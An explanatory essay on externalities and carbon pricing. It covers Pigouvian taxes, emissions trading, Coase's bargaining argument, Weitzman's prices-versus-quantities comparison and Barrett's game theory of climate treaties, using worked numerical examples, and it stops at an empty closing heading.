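# Externalities, carbon pricing and competition: can prices prevent environmental collapse?

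## What externalities, carbon prices and competitive pressure are

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who have no say in it and is not included in its price. Pollution is the usual example. Economists have long proposed charging polluters for the damage they do. The most prominent such charge is the carbon price, a payment for each tonne of greenhouse gas that a business or household emits. Because the payment raises costs, a firm or country that pays it may be at a disadvantage against rivals that do not, and some writers on the long-run future of civilisation doubt that such restraint can last.

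### Private cost, social cost and open access

CORE Econ's *Economics of the environment*, part of a free university textbook, describes a banana plantation that sprays a pesticide. The chemical runs off into the rivers, and fishing crews downstream catch less. The private cost of the bananas is what the plantation pays for, such as land, wages and the pesticide. The social cost is the private cost plus the crews' losses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one more tonne of bananas costs the plantation $400 to grow and costs the crews $100 in lost fish. The plantation profits from that tonne at any price above $400, but if the price is below $500, the crews lose more than the plantation gains. At $450, for example, the plantation makes $50 and the crews lose $100.

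A tax of $100 a tonne would internalise the external cost, meaning the plantation would have to count the damage when it decided how much to grow. Economists call a tax equal to the damage from one more unit of an activity a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. The crews and the plantation could also bargain, or the government could ban the chemical, as it did in the real case behind the textbook's example.

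Carbon dioxide works the same way over a much larger area and a much longer time. An airline passenger pays for the fuel and enjoys the trip, while the gas mixes through the atmosphere and warms everybody's climate. According to CORE Econ, two-thirds of the carbon dioxide people have added since the Industrial Revolution will still be in the air in a hundred years, and more than a third will be there in a thousand. Warming depends on this accumulated stock, so holding yearly emissions steady does not stop it. The concentration of carbon dioxide rose from 280 parts per million in 1750 to 410 in 2019. Bargaining is hopeless because billions of people are harmed and many of them are not yet born.

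The atmosphere is also a shared resource that nobody owns and nobody can keep others from using. Fisheries like this can collapse. A skipper earns the full price of every cod he lands, but the loss of a breeding fish falls on every boat that might have caught its offspring. If he spares a fish, he mostly leaves it for the next boat. On the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, yearly landings stayed between about 105,000 and 280,000 tonnes for a century. Industrial fishing pushed them to 740,000 tonnes in the late 1960s. By 1994 they were zero, and many of the old fishing towns had died with the industry.

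Resources that somebody owns and sells tend to fare better. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals, including copper, would become scarcer and more expensive over ten years. World population grew by 846 million in that time, yet the value of $1,000 worth of the metals fell to about $424 after inflation. Ten years is a short test, as CORE Econ points out, but when copper becomes expensive, mining companies do look for more of it and buyers look for substitutes. Cod also had a market price, but the right to take it out of the sea did not, and in most of the world the right to put carbon dioxide into the air has no price either. Small groups can sometimes manage shared resources without prices, through custom and informal agreement, as villages have done with irrigation and common land, but this is harder for nearly 200 states and eight billion people.

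### How a tax and a trading system treat one tonne

The two main forms of carbon price are a carbon tax and an emissions trading system. Under a tax, the government sets a charge per tonne and emitters decide how much to emit. Under a trading system, the government sets a legal cap on total emissions, divides the cap into permits and lets firms buy and sell them. The Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition's *What is Carbon Pricing?* explains that a tax makes the price predictable but not the quantity of emissions, while a trading system does the reverse.

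Cement production is a useful example because much of its carbon dioxide comes from heated limestone, which breaks down into lime and carbon dioxide, rather than from fuel. IRENA, the International Renewable Energy Agency, attributes 53% of the industry's emissions to this reaction and 35% to heating the kilns, with electricity and other operations making up the rest. A cement works that switched to a perfectly clean fuel would therefore still have more than half of its emissions. Making a tonne of ordinary Portland cement emits a world average of 673 kg of carbon dioxide, so one tonne of the gas corresponds to about 1.5 tonnes of cement.

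Suppose the works is in South Africa. The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* gives the main rate of the carbon tax there as 308 rand, or $18, per tonne in 2026. The manager compares that rate with the marginal abatement cost, the cost of cutting emissions by one more tonne. If replacing some of the burnt limestone with another material would cut a tonne for $10, the works saves money by doing it. If the cheapest remaining method costs $60, the works pays the government $18 and emits the tonne. Exemptions and offset credits can lower the amount it actually pays per tonne.

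If the works were in the European Union, it would fall under a trading system that has covered power generation and heavy industry since 2005. The operator needs an approved monitoring plan before the year begins. It then measures its emissions, pays an accredited verifier to check the figures, and reports them by 31 March of the following year. By 30 September it must hand over one permit for every tonne. An operator that hands over too few pays a penalty of €100 for each uncovered tonne, rising with inflation, and has its name published, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*.

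In spring 2026 a permit cost about €73. Suppose our works would have to spend €120 to avoid its tonne, while a power station elsewhere in the system could avoid one for €40 (again, invented figures). The power station makes the cut and sells its spare permit to the works. The station is €33 better off, the works saves €47, and total emissions are the same as they would have been without the trade, because the number of permits has not changed. Through such trades, firms make the cheapest cuts without any official having to know where they are.

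In practice the works receives some of its permits free, up to a benchmark described in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, a briefing for the European Parliament (López Hernández, 2026). The benchmark is the average emissions per tonne of product among the most efficient tenth of European plants, and a works that emits more has to buy permits for the difference. Under current law, free permits for cement shrink each year and end in 2034, while a border carbon adjustment, a charge on imports for the carbon emitted in making them, takes their place. Free permits make it cheaper to stay in business in Europe, as they are meant to, and the works still has a reason to cut emissions because it can sell any permit it no longer needs.

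### Three kinds of competition

Deep emissions cuts are expensive. The International Energy Agency's *Breakthrough Agenda Report 2025* estimates that early cement plants with near-zero emissions, which capture and store their carbon dioxide, will have production costs 75–150% above those of conventional plants. A company that voluntarily built one and sold its cement in an ordinary market would probably soon go out of business. This raises the general question behind carbon pricing of whether unrestrained competitors win when restraint is costly. The answer depends on who is competing and whether an authority has the power to charge them all.

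Firms under one government do have such an authority above them. If every cement works in a country pays the same carbon price, a works that limits its emissions no longer gives its rivals a free advantage. At €73 per tonne of CO2, and with no free permits, average cement would carry a carbon cost of about €49 per tonne, and a works with half the usual emissions would have a cost advantage of roughly €25 per tonne over an average competitor. Competition then pushes firms to lower their emissions, though the carbon price may not be high enough to cover the cost of carbon capture.

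The problem is worse between governments, because no world authority can levy the tax. A state that prices carbon bears the cost at home but shares the benefit with everyone, so each state is tempted to free ride, or benefit from other states' cuts without making its own. Firms can also move abroad or lose sales to imports, which raises emissions elsewhere. This is called carbon leakage, and fear of it can start a race to the bottom, in which jurisdictions weaken their rules one after another to keep business.

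In recent European politics, this pressure has won concessions but has not ended the carbon price. In the first half of 2026, Italy, Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania asked for a freeze on the benchmarks for free permits, and Estonia, France, Germany and Spain objected to parts of the tightening, citing energy prices and global competition. Member states still approved stricter benchmarks in June, by 17 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, and López Hernández puts the average cut in free permits at more than 16% compared with 2021. But the reform described in the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a page updated in September 2026, would give industry an additional €6 billion in free permits by 2030, continue free permits after that date, and lower the cap more slowly.

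When whole societies compete over centuries, the competition is between ways of life, and a society can win by growing faster, conquering others, drawing in migrants or being imitated. A people that leaves its coal in the ground may end up poorer and weaker than a neighbour that burns it, and after enough generations there may be nobody left who practises such restraint. Writers on this subject use the term "multipolar trap" for competition that drives every party to do what leaves all of them worse off. Guive Assadi calls a future that competition has shaped into something almost no one would have chosen an "evolutionary future". Over such a span, a government's ability to tax its cement works today is not enough, because the government, the treaty, or the habit of obeying either also has to outlast its rivals. But a society that ruins its own soil and water may be the one that disappears.

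A carbon price could therefore succeed completely among firms, partly among states, and still leave the question about centuries open.

### How much of the world pays, and how much it pays

The World Bank's annual survey, *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026), counts 87 carbon pricing policies in force, of which 47 are taxes and 40 are trading systems. The trading systems cover about 25% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and the taxes about 4%. The World Bank's announcement of the survey, *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026), puts the combined share at just over 29% and the average price at nearly $21 per tonne. Governments raised more than $107 billion from these policies in 2025, up from less than $30 billion in 2016. Direct carbon prices have doubled over the decade.

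Carbon prices vary widely around the $21 average, as a few entries from the World Bank dashboard show. The last column gives the share of each jurisdiction's own emissions that the policy covers.

| Policy | Form | Main price per tonne, 2026 | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Tax | $170 | 65% |
| European Union | Trading | $85 | 36% |
| California | Trading | $29 | 76% |
| South Africa | Tax | $18 | 82% |
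| China | Trading | $12 | 52% |
| Japan | Tax | $2 | 80% |
| Indonesia | Trading | $1 | 21% |

Governments collect much less per tonne than these headline prices. According to the dashboard, carbon prices cover 15.6 billion tonnes of emissions, so the $107 billion in revenue comes to about $7 a tonne, a third of the average price. This figure is rough because the revenue is for 2025 and the coverage is for 2026, but free permits probably explain much of the gap. China's national system, for example, gives its permits away.

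Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*, count only carbon dioxide and similarly find that 71% of emissions carry no price and less than 10% carry a price above $10 per tonne. They calculate that a price of $10 per tonne adds about 2% to the cost of petrol, well within the usual monthly movement of oil prices, while a price of $100 adds around 15%. Median estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide are above $100, so most emitters who pay anything pay for a small fraction of the harm they cause.

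### What counts as environmental collapse

Environmental collapse here means environmental damage severe enough to cause a large and lasting loss of population, output or social order. Ecologists use the word more broadly, and would say that the Grand Banks cod collapsed. The loss was a disaster for the towns that depended on the fish, but Canada as a whole kept its people, economy and institutions. Climate change could flood coasts, kill large numbers of people in heatwaves and make every country somewhat poorer than it would otherwise have been, without causing collapse in this sense.

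Serious damage leads to collapse only if something else happens too, such as the damage becoming self-reinforcing. In the Amazon, clearing forest reduces rainfall, drought makes fires more likely, and fires remove more forest, so past a certain point the loss continues even if farmers stop clearing land. Societies would also have to fail to adapt or recover. How likely these events are is a separate question from whether polluters pay.

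The case for a carbon price does not depend on a risk of collapse. In the textbook example, the plantation should pay for the fish it kills even though no civilisation depends on them. A missing or low carbon price is therefore good evidence of avoidable damage but fairly weak evidence of approaching collapse. Even a perfect carbon price would not rule out collapse, because it applies only to greenhouse gases. Overfishing and pesticides would need their own charges, quotas or bans.

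## Economic theory within one jurisdiction: how a price stops destructive competition

The tax on the banana plantation rests on an argument that the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou published in 1920. Within a single jurisdiction, a price on damage can stop rivals from ruining a resource they all depend on and give them a reason to compete over who can protect it most cheaply.

### Pigou's argument

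Owners decide how much to produce by comparing their own returns with their own costs. Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) distinguishes the private net product of a little more investment, which is the return to the investor, from its social net product, which is the return to everybody. Self-interest steers money and labour to their most valuable uses only when the two are equal. Pigou's examples of where they differ include game preserves whose rabbits overrun the neighbour's land, motor cars that wear out the roads, and factory smoke, which costs a town money in laundry, cleaning, extra lighting and spoiled vegetables. He called such harms "incidental uncharged disservices"; the word "externality" came later. According to Medema (2020), Pigou combined Henry Sidgwick's account of harmful spillovers with Alfred Marshall's method of studying marginal changes.

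In modern notation, let q be the amount a firm emits, B(q) the benefit it gets from emitting, C(q) its own cost and D(q) the damage to other people. The net gain to everybody is B(q) − C(q) − D(q). This is largest when one more unit would add nothing to it, which happens when

B′(q) = C′(q) + D′(q).

Each prime stands for the change from emitting one more unit. The firm should emit until the marginal benefit equals the marginal private cost plus the marginal external damage. A firm that ignores the damage keeps emitting until B′ = C′. A Pigouvian tax equal to D′ at the best level of emissions makes a firm that seeks only its own profit stop at that level.

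Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory burns coal at $40 a tonne. The first tonne is worth about $100 to the factory, and each further tonne is worth $1 less. The smoke from the first tonne does almost no damage, but each further tonne does 50 cents more damage than the one before. Without a tax, the factory burns 60 tonnes, because the sixtieth is worth the $40 it costs. That tonne also does $30 of damage to the neighbours. The best amount is 40 tonnes, because the fortieth is worth $60, which just covers its $40 price and $20 of damage. A tax of $20 a tonne raises what the factory pays to $60, so it stops at 40. The neighbours still put up with some smoke, because the first 40 tonnes together are worth more than their price plus the damage they do.

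Pigou proposed taxes on harmful activities and subsidies, which he called bounties, for helpful ones. He cited the special taxes on alcohol and Britain's petrol duty, which paid for roads. He also thought some problems, such as the height and spacing of buildings in a town, needed direct control. Economists were slow to apply any of this to pollution. Banzhaf (2020), citing Medema, notes that the environmental economics of the 1960s did not develop continuously from Pigou's work.

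### A thousand fish farms

The factory's neighbours do not compete with it. When polluters harm one another, competition can ruin them all. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary lake in Slate Star Codex's *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of an older text. He also used the lake in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay with a much wider thesis about competition.

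A thousand identical fish farms share a lake. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste lowers the monthly earnings of every farm, including its own, by $1. If all of them pollute, they earn nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm ran one, each would earn $700.

No farm has a reason to run a filter. A farm that switches its filter off saves $300 and loses $1 to its own waste, so it gains $299 whatever the others do. The other 999 farms lose a total of $999.

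Suppose every farm runs a filter and earns $700, and then a farmer called Steve turns his off. He now earns $999 and everybody else earns $699. His neighbours notice and do the same. Once more than 300 farms have stopped filtering, even the polluters earn less than $700. At 400, Steve earns $600 and the farms that still filter earn $300. Each farm still earns more with its own filter off, so eventually they all stop filtering and earn nothing.

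Steve then proposes a voluntary pact. Every farmer wants a pact, but each would most like to be the only one outside it. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and the signatories begin to drop out for the same reason as before.

A reply on the blog Nintil argues that Alexander is too gloomy about such traps in general, because most real dilemmas repeat, and people who keep meeting can learn to cooperate. The farmers on the lake do face the same choice every month. If they all threatened to switch off their filters permanently once anyone cheated, a cheat would gain $299 once and then lose $700 every month. But the threat is hard to believe. Steve's cheating costs each of the others $1 a month, and punishing him would cost each of them $699. They would probably let him off, and then the next farmer would try it. The threat is more believable among a few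 neighbours, because a single cheat noticeably harms each of them. This helps to explain how villages can manage irrigation by custom.

Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who does not filter. A Pigouvian tax would need the same authority behind it. Each farm without a filter would owe $999 a month, because that is the damage it does to the other farms. The farm bears the remaining $1 of damage itself, so it already takes that into account. The table shows one farm's monthly profit with and without the tax.

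| What the other 999 farms do | Farm filters | Farm pollutes, no tax | Farm pollutes, $999 tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filter | $700 | $999 | $0 |
| None filter | −$299 | $0 | −$999 |

Under the tax, a farm is $700 better off with a filter whatever the others do. Every farm therefore installs one, earns $700 and pays no tax. This works even if the farmers do not trust one another or care about the lake.

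The rate does not have to be exact here, since any tax above $299 would have the same effect. But at $250, every farm would leave its filter off, because paying the tax would be cheaper than filtering. The water would then improve only if some farms went out of business.

### A second lake without a tax

A second lake might have its own water, its own thousand farms and no tax. Farms on both lakes sell fish in the same market. The untaxed farms run no filters and earn nothing, while the taxed farms earn $700 a month each and can buy better nets, hire the best workers and survive a bad year. The pollution tax has given the first lake's farms a competitive advantage, so the second lake's government has good reason to adopt it too.

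This depends on where the damage falls. In this example, it stays within the jurisdiction and falls on the polluting industry itself. If it fell instead on people living by the water, the untaxed farms would earn $1,000 each and could undersell the taxed ones, which would still earn $700. The second jurisdiction as a whole would gain nothing, since its residents would lose the same million dollars a month that its farms made. But its fish industry would grow, and the owners would oppose any tax.

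If the waste took thirty years to build up, the untaxed lake might be ahead for most of that time. And if the waste drifted between the lakes, the untaxed farms would keep all their savings but bear only part of the damage. A state that emits carbon dioxide is in roughly the same position.

### Why one price finds the cheapest cuts

A law requiring filters would work as well as a tax for the fish farms because they are identical, but real polluters face different costs when they cut emissions. Suppose a brickworks and a glassworks each emit 100 tonnes, and the government wants them to cut a combined 80 tonnes. At the brickworks, the first tonne costs almost nothing to avoid, and each further tonne costs $1 more than the one before. At the glassworks, each further tonne costs $3 more than the one before.

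| Policy | Brickworks cuts | Glassworks cuts | Total cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts by law | 40 tonnes, the last costing $40 | 40 tonnes, the last costing $120 | $3,200 |
| Price of $60 per tonne | 60 tonnes, the last costing $60 | 20 tonnes, the last costing $60 | $2,400 |

Under the law, shifting one tonne of the cut from the glassworks to the brickworks would save about $80. Further shifts save money until the last tonne costs the same to cut at both. A price leads the firms to this point, much as permit trading moved one tonne's cut from the cement works to the power station. Both firms then have a marginal abatement cost of $60, and the cuts cost a quarter less in total than under the law.

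The firms may still prefer the law, because under a tax they would spend $2,400 on cuts and pay another $7,200 on the 120 tonnes they still emitted. The tax payment is a loss to the firms but not to society, because the government can spend the money or use it to lower other taxes. Free permits let firms keep that money, which helps explain why industries ask for free permits.

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman accepts that a single price shifts production to low-cost firms, but he considers this secondary unless total output is also right. In his example of an emergency airlift, ordering airlines to supply a set number of planes wastes some money, but that is better than offering an efficient price and getting too few planes.

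Under the tax, competition also lowers the cost of controlling pollution over time. Without the tax, no farm would pay more than $1 a month for a filter, because that is all it would save, so an inventor has no market. The tax raises that limit to $1,000. If an engineer then builds a filter that costs $200 a month to run, the first farm to install it earns $800 while its rivals earn $700, and the others have to install it too or fall behind.

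In *Carbon Pricing and Regulations Compared*, Pomerleau and Dolan (2021) similarly find that carbon pricing has a greater advantage over regulation when technology is changing. But a pollution tax does not fully reward inventors. Pigou pointed out that when rivals can copy an improvement, most of its value soon passes to the public as lower prices. Even with a correct tax, firms may therefore do too little research, and a government may need to subsidise it separately.

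### Coase on bargaining

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that economists in Pigou's tradition saw only one side of the harm. Stopping a factory's smoke hurts the factory, just as allowing it hurts the neighbours. He argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, and that if bargaining cost nothing, the factory and its neighbours would reach that outcome by themselves.

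Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray into a farmer's crops. A third steer destroys an extra $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in compensation. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. The law affects how much money each of them ends up with, but not the size of the herd.

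Coase recognized that bargaining has costs, because people have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He wrote that when smoke affects many people, government regulation may well do better than the market, though he believed that economists tended to overrate regulation.

The same difficulty arises at the lake. The other 999 farms could pay one farm $299 to run its filter, at about 30 cents each, and each would gain $1. But each would gain more by letting the other 998 pay. The farmers would also have to strike a thousand such bargains. Coase also considers a solution in which one company buys all the farms and runs the filters for its own benefit, but nobody can buy everything that carbon dioxide affects.

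Coase's second objection is to the tax itself. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, and a device that stops it costs $90 a year. A tax of $100 makes the factory install the device. But if the neighbours could avoid the damage by moving away at a cost of $40, the tax has made the factory spend $90 to prevent damage that could have been avoided for $40.

A government can meet this objection by setting the tax at the cost victims bear when they respond sensibly, which here is the $40 cost of moving. The factory would pay $40 and keep emitting smoke, and the neighbours would move away. Coase saw this answer but could not imagine how a government would collect the information it needed. For carbon dioxide, the equivalent of moving is adaptation, such as building sea walls or planting different crops. A carbon price should therefore reflect the cost of sensible adaptation plus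 the damage that adaptation cannot prevent. This makes the price harder to calculate, but there is still a case for having one.

### A tax or a cap when costs are uncertain

If a government knew every cost and benefit, a tax and a cap would give the same result, because it could work out the quantity of emissions each price would lead to. Weitzman asked which of the two does less harm when the government misjudges the cost of abatement.

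Suppose each tonne of a pollutant does $50 of damage, however much firms emit. The government expects the hundredth tonne of cuts to cost firms $50, so it can either tax emissions at $50 a tonne or cap them 100 tonnes below their current level. If every tonne turns out to cost $30 more to avoid than expected, the cap makes firms spend $80 on the last tonne to prevent $50 of damage. Under the tax, firms cut less, stopping when avoiding another tonne would cost more than the $50 of damage it would do.

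Suppose instead that a little more pollution would make a river unfit for swimming, which is one of Weitzman's examples. If abatement turned out to be expensive, a tax could let pollution exceed that level, while a cap would prevent that.

Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″².

B is the benefit of cleaner air or water, and C is the cost of cleaning it. B″ and C″ are the rates at which marginal benefit and marginal cost change as more pollution is cleaned up, and σ² measures the uncertainty about marginal cost. C″ is positive because each further unit costs more to clean up, and B″ is negative because each further unit brings less benefit. Setting a price therefore works better when marginal costs change faster than marginal benefits, and setting a quantity works better in the opposite case. Uncertainty about the damage does not appear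 in the formula because it affects both methods equally, unless it is correlated with the uncertainty about costs.

Many economists have concluded from this that taxes suit carbon dioxide, because one year's emissions add little to the stock in the air and a small change in them hardly alters the damage per tonne. Karp and Traeger (2025), in *Smart Cap*, accept that the damage curve is flat but reject the conclusion. If engineers find a cheaper way to cut emissions today, firms will emit less in later years too. That will leave less carbon dioxide in the air, so a tonne emitted today will do less damage. Emissions should therefore respond less to news about costs than they would under a fixed tax. This weakens the case for a tax over a cap, though the better choice still depends on how steeply abatement costs rise.

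Karp and Traeger propose permits that cover more emissions when the permit price rises and fewer when it falls. California already uses a rougher version, a trading system with a minimum and a maximum price. In *Environmental and Energy Policy and the Economy* (2020), edited by Kotchen, Stock and Wolfram, Robert Stavins argues that such design features can matter more than the choice between a tax and a trading system.

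### Whether a government can know the damage

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that no planner can gather it. *An Austrian Critique of Using Carbon Taxes to Manage Climate Catastrophe Risk* (Sheehan, 2024) applies this argument to carbon. Sheehan argues that governments have no reliable way to convert climate damage into today's money, because the damage lies far in the future and depends on what people will value then, which nobody has revealed by buying or selling. If governments set the tax too high, they irreversibly transfer wealth from the present generation to later ones.

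Pigou himself had such doubts. *The History of Pollution ‘Externalities’ in Economic Thought* (Spash, 2021) quotes a later book in which Pigou called the difficulty of finding the right rates "extraordinarily great". He asked how anyone could calculate what factory smoke adds to the public's washing and cleaning bills.

Much of the scattered knowledge concerns the cost of cutting emissions. A carbon price uses this knowledge because each firm decides how much to cut based on its own costs, and a permit market combines these decisions into a public price. On the cost half of the problem, Hayek's argument supports a price over detailed regulation.

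The damage is harder to estimate, but an approximate figure can still be useful. In the coal example, the 20 excess tonnes cost society $300 more than they are worth. A tax of $10, half the correct rate, would reduce that loss to $75, and so would a tax of $30, one and a half times the correct rate. Only a tax of more than $40, double the correct rate, would be worse than no tax. The objection is therefore serious if a government might overestimate the damage by a factor of two or more, and much less serious if it is likely to underestimate it.

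Charging nothing for pollution also amounts to guessing that the damage is zero, which is a poor guess wherever pollution does harm. Governments can avoid estimating the damage by setting a cap and letting firms trade permits to meet it cheaply, though they still have to decide how much pollution to allow. The smaller state and sound money that Sheehan would prefer would not make emitters take into account the losses of the people they harm.

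### Cost-shifting as the normal case

Critics on the left object to the idea that externalities are occasional faults in markets that otherwise work. The economist K. William Kapp, whose work Spash defends, held that businesses shift costs onto others deliberately and routinely because it is profitable. He doubted that anyone could express the resulting harm in money. He also thought that pollution taxes did not reduce the power of business, and he wanted governments to set minimum standards through regulation and planning.

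Condon's *Is Climate Change an Externality?* describes a related argument in Alyssa Battistoni's book *Free Gifts*, that a struggle between classes with unequal power determines who bears social costs. On this view, no market outcome can be called the best, because unequal power shapes them all.

Kapp's description fits the lake well. Every month, each farm that turns off its filter deliberately shifts $999 of costs onto others, and competition pushes even reluctant farmers to do the same. The case for a tax still holds, because a tax works the same way whether cost-shifting is rare or universal. If it is universal, governments need many more taxes, quotas and bans than Pigou's followers expected.

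The point about power is more damaging. The thousand fish farmers are equally strong, and each is both polluter and victim, so all of them would gain by voting for the tax. But the plantation's owners may be richer than the fishing crews and able to block a tax, and Pigou's condition gives only the right rate, not a way for the crews to win the political fight. Measuring harm in money can also favour the rich. If the crews earn little, their lost income is small and so is the tax. A government can give their losses extra weight, but it doesn't have to.

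Condon, a law professor, would prefer governments to try to eliminate pollution rather than seek its optimal level. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, the US Congress told regulators to protect public health and rejected economic analysis as a guide. Carmakers then faced costs that looked ruinous until they invented the catalytic converter, which Condon argues they did only because the law threatened to shut them down.

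This is good evidence that a strict rule can force invention, but it does not show that a high enough price would have failed to do so. Uniform rules also cost more than a price when polluters differ, as the brickworks and the glassworks do. Pomerleau and Dolan judge that a carbon tax whose revenue the government returns to the economy would cost less than regulations with a similar effect.

Rules have a clearer advantage where damage rises suddenly at some threshold, or where nobody can measure the pollution. Weitzman's example is open-pit mines that pollute nearby waterways. Measuring how much seeps into the ground is difficult or impossible, so a government cannot charge by the tonne, but an inspector can easily check whether a mine has installed the required equipment.

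## Game theory between states: why global damage stays underpriced

No government can tax states the way the lake's government taxed its farms, so each state is tempted to free ride. An example with ten countries illustrates how low carbon prices then fall and how little a treaty may raise them.

### Ten countries and one atmosphere

Suppose the world has ten identical countries, and every tonne of carbon dioxide emitted anywhere costs each of them $10. A tonne therefore does $100 of damage altogether. Cuts become more expensive as a country makes more of them: the tenth tonne costs $10, the fiftieth $50 and the q-th q dollars. A country that cuts q tonnes then spends q²/2 in all. If the ten countries together cut Q tonnes, each country's net gain, compared with a world without any cuts, is

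10Q − q²/2.

A country acting alone counts only the $10 per tonne that it saves itself, so it sets a carbon price of $10 and cuts 10 tonnes. When all ten countries do this, they cut 100 tonnes in total, and each nets $950, which is $1,000 of avoided damage less $50 of costs. If they acted together, they would count the full $100 per tonne, set a price of $100 and cut 100 tonnes each. Each would then avoid $10,000 of damage at a cost of $5,000, and net $5,000.

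Suppose they all promise to do this, but one goes back to a price of $10. It cuts 90 fewer tonnes, so it suffers $900 of extra damage but saves $4,950 in costs. It nets $9,050, while the nine that keep their promise net $4,100 each. A country's best price is $10 whatever the others charge, just as a fish farm did best with its filter off.

If countries acted purely out of self-interest, each of 200 identical countries would set only a two-hundredth of the right price. Real countries are less equal. A large country, or a union of states, that suffered 30% of the world's damage would set 30% of the right price.

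Countries acting separately may also choose the wrong kind of price. *Pricing Pollution* (Mideksa, 2020) extends Weitzman's comparison of taxes and caps to many countries. The flexibility of a tax saves a country's own firms money but makes pollution less predictable for other countries, a harm that the country ignores when it chooses the tax. This problem doesn't arise in the ten-country example, because every tonne there does the same damage. But where damage per tonne rises with total pollution, the problem grows with the number of countries exposed. For an unexpected change in costs that hit 200 countries at once, taxes everywhere would be better than caps only if marginal costs rose more than 80,000 times as steeply as marginal benefits fell.

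### Why only three countries stay in the treaty

Firms that sign a contract can sue each other if one breaks it. A state can take another to the International Court of Justice, but the accused state does not have to defend itself there or accept the punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means no member would do better by leaving.

The economist Scott Barrett built a theory of treaties on this constraint. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes that treaties can achieve little more than countries acting alone when many countries share the resource. *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the FAO, the United Nations food agency, works through a case with the same structure as the ten-country example. Treaty members choose the cuts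 that are best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Any country may join or leave, and the remaining members then adjust their cuts.

If the treaty has n members, a tonne of emissions costs them 10n dollars in total, so they set that price and cut 10n tonnes each, while each country outside the treaty still cuts 10 tonnes.

| Members | Price inside the treaty | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | World total |
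|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $950 | $9,500 |
| 2 | $20 | $1,000 | $1,150 | $11,200 |
| 3 | $30 | $1,150 | $1,550 | $14,300 |
| 4 | $40 | $1,400 | $2,150 | $18,500 |
| 9 | $90 | $4,150 | $8,150 | $45,500 |
| 10 | $100 | $5,000 | – | $50,000 |

A member of the ten-country treaty nets $5,000. If it left, the other nine would lower their price to $90, and it would net $8,150. That is less than the $9,050 it would net if they kept their price unchanged, but still far more than it nets by staying. A member of a four-country treaty nets $1,400 and would net $1,550 by leaving. A member of a three-country treaty nets $1,150 and would net the same outside. Barrett assumes that an indifferent country joins, so the stable treaty has three members. It raises the world's total gain from $9,500 to $14,300, about 12% of the improvement that full cooperation would bring.

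Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, split a country's decision to join into two steps, which makes the reason clearer. Take a country that would become the n-th member. It first raises its own cut from 10 tonnes to the amount that the existing members already make. In the example, this leaves it 50(n − 2)² dollars worse off. Then all n members, now a larger group, cut another 10 tonnes each, which is always worth $50 to the newcomer. Its gain from joining is therefore

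50 − 50(n − 2)².

By joining, the second member gains $50, the third gains nothing and the fourth loses $150. The tenth would lose $3,150. The others reward each new member by cutting more, but this reward stays the same while the cost of joining keeps rising.

The number of countries does not appear in the formula. If there were 200 countries, each still losing $10 from every tonne, the stable treaty would still have three members and would achieve about 0.03% of the possible improvement.

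### Why treaties do least where they could do most

The treaty in this example has three members no matter how much there is to gain. Barrett found that other assumptions allow much larger treaties, but mainly when cooperation is worth little. To see why, take a simpler case in which each country can cut only one tonne, at a fixed cost, and that tonne still saves every country $10.

| Cost of each country's tonne | Members of the stable treaty | World gain from the treaty | World gain if all ten cut |
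|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | 10 | $50 | $50 |
| $55 | 6 | $270 | $450 |
| $25 | 3 | $225 | $750 |

If cutting a tonne costs $95, it is worthwhile only for a group of all ten countries, because nine together save only $90 from each tonne. If one country left, the other nine would stop cutting, so each country stays, but gains only $5. If cutting a tonne costs $25, three members together save $30 from each tonne, so they cut. A fourth country would pay $25 to save itself $10, and since the three will cut with or without it, it stays out. A treaty holds together when its members would stop cutting if anybody left, and they would do that only if the treaty was barely worth having.

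The table also shows that cheaper technology can reduce the actual gain from a treaty. When the cost falls from $55 to $25, the possible gain rises by $300, but the actual gain falls by $45 because the treaty shrinks from six members to three.

Karp and Simon argue that such examples have made economists too pessimistic. They prove that the three-member limit holds if every tonne does the same damage, if each country would make at least some cuts alone, and if the marginal abatement cost rises at a steady or increasing rate. Without the last condition, a treaty can be any size. Suppose, in the original example, that a new technology held the marginal cost at $35 from the thirty-fifth tonne to the hundredth, and that no country could cut more than 100 tonnes. Three members would still cut 30 tonnes each, but four would cut 100 each, because each tonne would save the four of them $40 in total,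 more than the $35 it cost. The fourth country would gain about $160 by joining, because the other three would cut so much more. The world would cut 460 tonnes instead of 160.

This objection has some merit, because costs often do level off where one technology replaces another. It also suggests that the most helpful research for a treaty would be into technologies that become worthwhile only when several countries act together, since these could bring in new members. Making the cuts that countries already make slightly cheaper would do little.

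Barrett's theory is also a reason to be careful about judging a treaty by how many countries sign it. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. This could mean they had overcome free riding or had promised only what they would have done anyway. The biodiversity convention was easy to sign because it settled principles and left the sums of money for later.

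### Repetition, payments and trade penalties

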